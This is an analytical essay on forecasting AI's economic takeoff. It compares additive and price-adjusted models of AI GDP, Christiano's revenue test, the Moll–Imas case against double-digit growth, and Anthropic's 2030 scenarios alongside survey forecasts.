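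Suppose AI output was $251 billion in 2025 and the rest of world output was $118 trillion, growing at 3% a year. If AI output grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would reach half of world output after a little over seven years. With an annual factor of 27, it would reach half in less than two years, and the first one-year doubling of world output would begin within eleven months. At that faster rate, world output would grow by 8.5% in 2026, whereas the IMF expects 3.1%.

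Putting 27 into the sum is clearly wrong. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. People bought about 745 times as much AI in 2025 as in 2023 because its price had fallen by a factor of about 125. At 2025 prices, AI GDP was $0.3 billion in 2023, $9 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025. The growth during 2025 is then worth $242 billion, compared with $30 trillion at 2023 prices.

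The additive model assumes that a dollar of AI output can replace a dollar of anything else. This is true at least for exchange at current prices, since someone who sells $100 of AI services can buy $100 of food. The model should therefore measure AI output by spending, adjusted only for general inflation, which gives a growth factor of about 2.4. The factor of 27 measures growth in quantity, so it should be used in a formula that also accounts for falling prices, such as the CES formula.

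We can use the two growth rates to estimate the elasticity in that formula. Each year the price of AI GDP fell about 11-fold and its quantity rose about 27-fold, which implies an elasticity of ln 27 / ln 11, or about 1.4. At this elasticity, the largest growth factor that still gives a slow takeoff is a little under 25, so 27 would be slightly too high. The true elasticity could be lower, perhaps even below 1, because falling prices weren't the only reason people bought more AI. They also learned what it could do, and investors paid for a lot of training.

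### How chained indices weight AI's growth

Statisticians use a chained index as the standard way to handle goods whose prices fall quickly. They compare each year's output only with the year before and multiply the yearly growth factors together, instead of valuing every year's output at the prices of one distant year.

For each pair of years, they calculate growth twice, first at the earlier year's prices and then at the later year's. If p stands for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years, the growth factors are

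L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ and P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

The Fisher index is their geometric mean, √(L·P). BEA uses this method for US GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey use it for AI GDP.

An example shows how much this matters. In it, non-AI output is $30 trillion in 2024 and grows by 2% in 2025 with no inflation, and AI output follows Korinek and McKelvey's estimates.

| How AI output is valued | Growth of total output in 2025 |
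|---|---|
| At 2023 prices | 99% |
| At 2024 prices | 11% |
| At 2025 prices | 2.8% |
| Chained Fisher index | 6.8% |
| Current spending, with no quality adjustment | 2.5% |

The quantities are the same in the first four rows. An economist using 2023 prices would conclude that the economy had doubled in a year, while one using 2025 prices would find ordinary growth.

In the chained index, the quality adjustment raises growth by 1.8 percentage points in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey report almost the same numbers, 2 points for 2024 and 4 for 2025, as an upper bound on what AI's unmeasured improvement could have added to US growth. The gain would reach that bound only if every improvement in AI passed directly into final goods and services. If a law firm's AI system becomes 16 times better per dollar, GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better legal work. The small productivity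 effects found by Carollo and colleagues suggest that the actual gain was far below the bound.

AI's weight in a chained index depends on its share of current spending. In Korinek and McKelvey's data, that share roughly doubles each year while the quantity of AI grows 27-fold. If the price fell as fast as the quantity rose, the share would stop growing. Korinek and McKelvey point to semiconductors, whose output grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. They also compare AI to a country whose exports grow so much that their price collapses, and the country gains little from selling more.

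### The basket-of-goods objection

The doubling test uses real output, so its result depends on which goods people buy. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it much cheaper to produce and the other half only 10% cheaper. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $50. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $45. An income of $100 buys 2 baskets in the first case and about 2.2 in the second, although the second requires far better AI.

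This is a good objection to treating output as a measure of AI's power. A world with 10,000-fold improvements might already be very strange, but output measured with a fixed basket of goods would barely reflect that.

Official indices update the basket, though, and the result changes if people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. If people always spent half their money on each kind of good, a chained index would show output rising 3.3-fold in the first case and 105-fold in the second. If they instead spent a shrinking share on the cheaper goods, as they do when the elasticity is below 1, the two cases would differ less. The objection therefore applies most strongly when AI improves things that people don't want much more of.

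### How AI's growth could enter the statistics abruptly

Korinek and McKelvey are more concerned about what happens if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers than about current GDP figures. They don't claim that the failure to measure AI's improvement distorts headline GDP by much today. Buyers now compare each AI system with the previous one, so the price of a given capability keeps falling. They may later compare AI with the wages of people who do the same work. AI prices could then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth that had gone unmeasured could appear in GDP, "potentially abruptly".

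If AI GDP starts at $251 billion, its quantity grows 27-fold and its price falls 11-fold, spending reaches about $610 billion a year later. If the price stays the same, spending reaches $6.8 trillion. The technology improves at the same speed in both cases, so gradual progress could also produce a sudden rise in output if the price holds steady.

But it's unclear why the price would stay high. AI companies compete with each other as well as with lawyers, which should push the price of a system that replaces a $100 lawyer towards the cost of computing, even if that is far below $100. The price could stay close to wages if only a few companies sold such systems, or if computing were scarce and buyers bid up its price. But scarce computing would also slow the growth in quantity, so a 27-fold rise at a constant price seems unlikely. AI would probably also replace people in some tasks years before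 others, which would spread the change out over time.

Korinek and McKelvey see early signs that the fall in AI prices is slowing, as computing gets more expensive and businesses use AI coding tools more heavily. A forecaster could check for this by tracking AI spending and capabilities. If spending starts growing faster while capabilities improve at the same pace as before, prices must be falling more slowly.

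### Doubts about the quality adjustment

The factor of 27 is based on test scores, which are a poor guide to the value of output. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) adds that extra speed and power may be very useful to buyers up to a point and much less useful beyond it. Someone who uses AI to write routine emails gains little from a system that can also solve research problems.

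The adjustment is also far larger than the ones statisticians normally make. In the US consumer price index, the quality-adjusted price of a computer fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, or roughly 10% a year. In Korinek and McKelvey's index, the price of inference falls by three quarters every six months.

Their index also tracks the cheapest model in each tier. Customers who stay with a more expensive model, because they trust it or have built their software around it, don't receive the full price cut. On the other hand, a new top tier enters the index only a month after it appears, so the index leaves out the initial gain from abilities that nobody could buy before. Official statistics have made the same mistake with other technologies. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 points a year because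 it left out mobile phones.

They acknowledge most of the weaknesses, including that people tend to use powerful models for trivial jobs. Their method also assumes that profit margins stayed stable, since it combines the cost of computing with the selling price of AI services. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research in his positions at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia.) *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the paper, treats the growth rates of 2,000% to 2,600% as signals of productive capacity, not of ordinary GDP or welfare. It recommends publishing such figures with uncertainty bands, which seems sensible when so many inputs are guesses.

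Korinek and McKelvey reply that the growth would be extraordinary even if they had overstated the improvement in quality. This is true, but a much smaller adjustment could still change the forecast. With spending growing 2.4-fold a year, a price fall of about 25% a year would raise the growth factor of AI output to the additive model's limit of 3.2. Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical agencies already record price falls of 20% to 30% a year in technology industries, though they treat them as outliers. A forecaster who deflated AI spending by the usual official methods and added the result directly to non-AI output could therefore forecast a fast takeoff instead of a slow one.

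## AI revenue and growth forecasts so far

The doubling test can't give a result until the world economy is already accelerating. Christiano later proposed an earlier sign, the amount of revenue AI generates before it is powerful enough to double world output every year.

### Christiano's revenue test

On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before the whole economy is automated, so full automation looks like a natural extension of the earlier trend. On the fast view, they earn less by then, but Christiano didn't know how much less. His range ran from $10 million, about what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, just below the slow view's figure.

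That range covers six factors of ten, and he treated each as equally likely. Every tenfold rise in revenue without explosive growth therefore rules out another sixth of the fast view's range, while the slow view predicted the rise all along. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted the evidence. Here the odds of a slow takeoff multiply by

6 / (13 − log₁₀ of yearly revenue in dollars)

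| Yearly AI revenue, with no explosive growth yet | Part of the fast view's range ruled out | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Chance of fast takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 14% |
| $10 trillion | all of it | no limit | 0% |

Christiano guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. He thought they were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. He also thought existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress or changes in regulation.

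Until explosive growth arrives, the evidence can only favour the slow view. Christiano accepts this as normal in such disputes. If one person expects a bus at exactly noon and another expects it at a random time before noon, every minute without a bus counts against the second person.

The revenue test is easier to pass than the doubling test. In the additive model, with the rest of world output at $118 trillion, AI output is about $14 trillion when the first one-year doubling begins, even if it grows tenfold every year. It is below $10 trillion only if it grows by a factor of more than about 13 a year. If the factor is between 3.2 and 13, takeoff is therefore fast by the doubling test, but AI earns more before explosive growth than Christiano's fast view allows. High AI revenue can thus be evidence against a sudden breakthrough by an obscure project but only weak evidence against a steep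 rise in total output.

### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about earlier AI

One critic objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for the other side. The critic expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and regards today's language models as a different technology, so expecting that takeoff doesn't imply any forecast of their revenue. Similarly, a physicist can't derive the half-life of tritium from conservation of energy. The physicist would have to estimate it from other knowledge, and a wrong estimate wouldn't be evidence against the law.

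Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does imply something about earlier systems. He argued that if language models transform the world before the critic's kind of AI arrives, that is a slow takeoff, whatever people call the technology. The critic must therefore expect either that revenue from earlier systems will stop growing below about $10 trillion, or that the new kind of AI will arrive first. Christiano asked on what principle an impact of $1 trillion was possible but $10 trillion was not.

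The critic's better argument is that the early rows of the table are weak evidence for the controversial prediction, which is that AI revenue will reach the trillions. Nobody sensible would have predicted that revenue would stay below $1 billion forever, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were using crude machine translation in the 1990s. Passing $1 billion should therefore hardly change anyone's mind.

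Christiano's equal weights make the first billion in revenue look more informative than it was. He defended the update for a different reason, which was that people hadn't known in advance whether deep learning could handle customer support or write useful code. His own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%. Most of that increase came from what the systems could do, and the revenue mainly confirmed that these abilities were worth something.

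He also conceded that the fast view might remain plausible until AI earned $100 trillion a year. Extending the range that far lowers the factor at $100 billion from 3 to 2.3. The test depends more on where a believer in fast takeoff expects earlier AI to level off. If they expect it to match the internet, which the critic valued at more than $10 trillion, AI revenue so far doesn't count against their view.

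### AI revenue since 2023

Christiano's expectation of $10 billion within two or three years has held up. If the leading companies earned about $1 billion in 2023, as he roughly guessed, Todd's growth factors of 3.2 for 2024 and 4.7 for 2025 give about $15 billion in 2025. The eightfold yearly rate of early 2026 would bring the 2026 total to about $120 billion if it lasted all year. That would raise the factor in favour of slow takeoff from 2.1 to 3.1 in twelve months. Every later figure depends on Christiano's rough guess for 2023.

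Cloud companies are growing more slowly than AI companies, but from a much larger base. Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Even if AI accounted for the entire increase, it would have added about $45 billion a year. Some of that money comes from AI companies that rent computing power, so adding it to their own revenue would count it twice.

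Christiano suspected that cost would be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on which transactions take place between firms. When a search company runs its own AI model on its own chips, for example, there is no such transaction. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP fits this suggestion well, since they calculate it from the cost of computing. Their figure of $251 billion for 2025 is far above the revenue figure and gives a factor of about 3.7.

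However, a commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that rising revenue also fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products that never lead to AGI. A bubble would affect AI GDP more than revenue, because nearly half of AI GDP in 2025 was computing for training and research, which investors largely funded in the hope of later sales. The second possibility is the critic's plateau again, which only further growth can test.

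### Extrapolating US AI GDP

Nominal AI GDP in the US grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.45 a year. A conditional forecast from the additive model assumes that AI GDP keeps growing at this rate while all other US output, about $30.5 trillion in 2025, grows 5% a year in current dollars (2% real growth plus 3% inflation).

| Year | AI GDP, $ trillion | Other output, $ trillion | AI share | Growth of total, current dollars |
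|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.25 | 30.5 | 0.8% | – |
| 2026 | 0.61 | 32.0 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 2027 | 1.51 | 33.6 | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 2028 | 3.69 | 35.3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 2029 | 9.04 | 37.1 | 19.6% | 18.3% |
| 2030 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| 2031 | 54.3 | 40.9 | 57.0% | 55.8% |

AI output overtakes all other output early in 2031. In real terms, the US economy completes a four-year doubling around the start of 2031 and begins its first one-year doubling a little over a year later. This is a slow takeoff, as expected from a growth factor well below 3.2. Real growth is still far faster than in almost any professional forecast, at about 4.5% in 2027 and 7.8% in 2028.

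The data for 2026 can't yet confirm or refute this path. The path implies real growth of about 3.1% for the year, slightly below the average of the annual rates in the second and third quarters (2.2% and 4.3%), but growth of 3% is common in an ordinary expansion. AI output adds about 1.2 percentage points to 2026 growth on this path. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) includes an estimate that AI capital spending contributed 1.39 points over the four quarters to September, but capital spending is not AI output, so the similarity is a coincidence.

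The path becomes much easier to falsify from 2027. If AI GDP comes in well below $1.5 trillion that year, the growth factor has fallen. If it reaches $1.5 trillion but total growth stays at 5%, then other output grew only 2.3% and AI was replacing other production instead of adding to it. The second result would be worse for the additive model, because forecasters can lower the growth factor but can't simply add the two curves if AI output reduces other output. Forecasters should also adjust for inflation, since high inflation could produce 7.6% growth in current dollars even without AI.

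The investment this path requires may become implausible before the output does. At Wachter and Wachter's ratio of 86 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly AI output, the step from 2027 to 2028 requires about $1.9 trillion of new capital, plus $0.3 trillion to replace the quarter of the existing stock that wears out each year. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, which would bring the total to roughly $1.25 trillion. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects more than $10 trillion of total AI capital spending by the end of the decade. Including replacement, reaching the AI output in the 2029 row takes about $9 trillion of total investment from 2025, and reaching the 2030 row takes about $22 trillion. The path therefore looks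 affordable until about 2029, but after that it needs either much better software or far more money than even Patel expects.

The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey expect growth to continue, and most put the next recession in 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. A collapse then would end the extrapolated trend in the years when its growth becomes dramatic.

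### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas answer "Probably not". They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. They are replying to people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner mentions 30% and beyond in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

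Moll and Imas believe that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that a standard textbook growth model with ordinary-looking parameter values can produce an explosion in output. In such a model, machines replace workers, so the supply of labour no longer limits production and adding more machines no longer brings diminishing returns. But they argue that explosive growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once, each of which corresponds to some part of the two-curve model.

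| Assumption | Counterpart in the two-curve model |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | AI output keeps growing quickly even when it is large |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | AI output can replace other output |
| Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Demand and capital keep up with AI output |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | The remainder keeps growing at its usual rate |
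| AI automates research, so technology grows explosively | The growth factor of AI output stays high or rises |

The second assumption is a version of the Baumol effect. It fails if customers want things AI can't fully produce, such as messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, or services people value because a person provides them. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, so people could gain more than the statistics show.

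Requiring all five assumptions is too strict, because double-digit growth doesn't need a research explosion. The extrapolation above reaches it with a constant growth factor, and Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario reaches 18% a year while technology improves at a fixed rate. The assumptions are also related, since AI that quickly automates the whole economy would probably automate much of research too. Double-digit growth therefore looks more likely if it depends on four related assumptions than if it depends on five independent ones.

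Moll and Imas also argue that people should think about income levels before growth rates. For Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years, which might seem a bold forecast, growth would need to be only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth rose gradually from today's 2%, it would have to end up above these rates to reach the same levels in the same time. Moll and Imas bet that most people would give much lower forecasts if they started from levels.

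Calculating the implied level of output is a useful check on casual mentions of 15% growth. On the extrapolated path, real US output in 2032 would be more than four and a half times its 2025 level, and a forecaster who finds that absurd should reject the path. But that judgment relies on intuitions formed over a lifetime of 2% growth, and someone in 1700 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

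### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will not rise by 15% or more in any one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. According to EconoTimes, he would receive $20,000 if he wins and pay $80,000 if he loses. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel have taken the other side, while Robin Hanson supports Moll's. Measuring from the previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession, which Yudkowsky also wanted to exclude in his unfinished bet with Christiano.

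At these stakes, a bettor who cares only about expected money should take Moll's side if the chance of 15% growth is below 20%, and the other side if it is higher. So the bet shows that Moll puts the chance below 20%, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". His opponents may need to put the chance above 20% before they bet, because they win only in a far richer world, where $80,000 would matter less to them.

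The extrapolation gives an estimate of how fast AI GDP would have to grow for Moll to lose the bet. With a growth factor of 2.45, growth per person falls just short of 15% in 2029 and is well above it in 2030. Moll would still lose with a factor as low as 1.72, which would bring AI GDP to about $19 trillion in 2033. He would also lose if AI GDP grew for eight years at Google Cloud's current rate, a factor of 1.82. A supporter of Moll therefore has to expect AI spending either to slow well below its recent pace or to replace other output instead of adding to it. Both are plausible, and the capital requirements are a good reason to expect a slowdown.

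EconoTimes also reports an intermediate forecast from the economist Gad Levanon, who expects growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if the US avoids a recession. He expects this because companies will make a second round of investments, in products that use the new AI capacity, such as robots and driverless trucks.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios for the US economy, without assigning them probabilities, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They calculate AI's direct effect on productivity by multiplying the fraction of tasks AI could be used for, how widely people use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use. Extra capital then raises output further.

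The first two quantities together give the share of all work done with AI, which Korinek and colleagues put at 1.4% in mid-2026. The last column gives the growth factor this implies for each scenario. The dollar figures come from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), and the comparable figure for January 2026 is $30.98 trillion.

| Scenario | Work done with AI in 2030 | Gain in productivity per task | GDP in January 2030, $ trillion | GDP compared with no AI | Yearly growth factor of AI's share of work |
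|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 34.10 | +1.6% | 1.35 |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 36.34 | +8.3% | 1.85 |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 44.44 | +32% | 2.4 |

Growth averages about 4% a year in the substantial scenario and 9.4% in the extreme one, where it reaches 15% by 2030. As in the two-curve model, the scenarios barely differ through 2027 and then diverge.

The "extreme" scenario is close to a continuation of the recent trend. In it, AI's share of work grows at almost the same rate as nominal AI GDP did between 2023 and 2025. Between January 2026 and January 2030, total output rises by 46% in the additive extrapolation above, with inflation removed, and by 43% in the extreme scenario. This agreement is partly luck, because Korinek and colleagues assumed the 2030 values and a share of work is not the same quantity as a sum of money. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who dismisses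 the extreme scenario needs a reason to expect AI's spread to slow.

In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so cheap AI work can't make up for a shortage of human work. Output still rises steeply because AI keeps spreading to new work, which is the exception to the Baumol effect that Aghion and colleagues identified. The low elasticity would matter more later, when AI had taken over most office work and physical work remained. The extrapolated path grows about 21% in real terms during 2029, faster than the extreme scenario, and the two would diverge further each year.

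Korinek and colleagues also leave out most of the feedback from AI research. In their model, AI raises productivity through new ideas by well under 1% in every scenario, because research still needs physical work. They acknowledge that their framework omits some feedback and can't generate explosive growth, so their estimate is probably a lower bound. They also exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Their modest scenario differs from the two-curve extrapolation mainly because AI spreads slowly. In their extreme scenario, AI spreads fast, as in the extrapolation, but its output can't replace everything else.

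EconoTimes reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, though he called the prospect outlandish. The public's expectations are more moderate. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers imply an 8% rise in GDP by 2030. For a task that suits AI, a quarter of respondents expected a speed-up of less than 10%, while another quarter expected AI to make the work at least 2.8 times as fast.

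### What economists and forecasters expected

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast for US growth in every group was 2.5% a year, above the usual official projections of about 2% but far below a takeoff.

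The respondents' forecasts allowed for continued progress in AI. Economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. They gave 14% to a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

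Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, a rate the additive extrapolation passes in 2027. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises economists' written reasons for their forecasts, which conflict with several parts of the two-curve model. Some economists expect slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers, and others expect shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Both would lower the growth factor of AI output. Some point to work that still depends on people, which limits substitution. Others expect ageing, falling immigration, trade wars and conflict to slow the growth of non-AI output, which is undisturbed in the additive model.

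Double-digit growth has no precedent in a developed economy, and some economists gave this as a reason for scepticism. This argument is weaker than the others because the two-curve model also predicts no double-digit growth before a takeoff. Slow adoption is a much better argument, and the respondents could already see evidence of it.

Some of the capability forecasts now look too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI had moved faster than almost everyone expected. The forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated it most. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. This is a reason to raise the 14% chance that economists gave the rapid scenario, but even raising it to 50%,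 with their other views unchanged, would increase their average growth forecast by less than half a percentage point.

Karger and colleagues divided the disagreement among experts into a part due to different expectations about AI and a part due to different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The second part was larger, which contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

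*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts that show how much two calculations can differ because of beliefs about the economy. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07% a year to growth. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With a 27% saving in labour costs on each, productivity rises 0.7% over the decade. In the two-curve model, his estimate is incompatible with the growth factor, because it implies that AI output levels off while it is still tiny.

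Epoch AI's GATE model is at the high end of the forecasts, with growth of about 30% a year by 2035. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% needs something like 50–70%. The modellers did not expect growth to accelerate so early. But GATE also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at about $25 trillion, some 65 times what the five largest investors spent. GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do, so this gap doesn't refute it, but the model is a poor guide to when real investors will pay for a takeoff. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade.

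Better evidence about AI may not bring technologists and economists closer to agreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they may start from different beliefs. An economist whose starting point is two centuries of slow technology adoption can still forecast 3% growth as AI passes more tests. AI spending and the growth of non-AI output are more informative to that economist.
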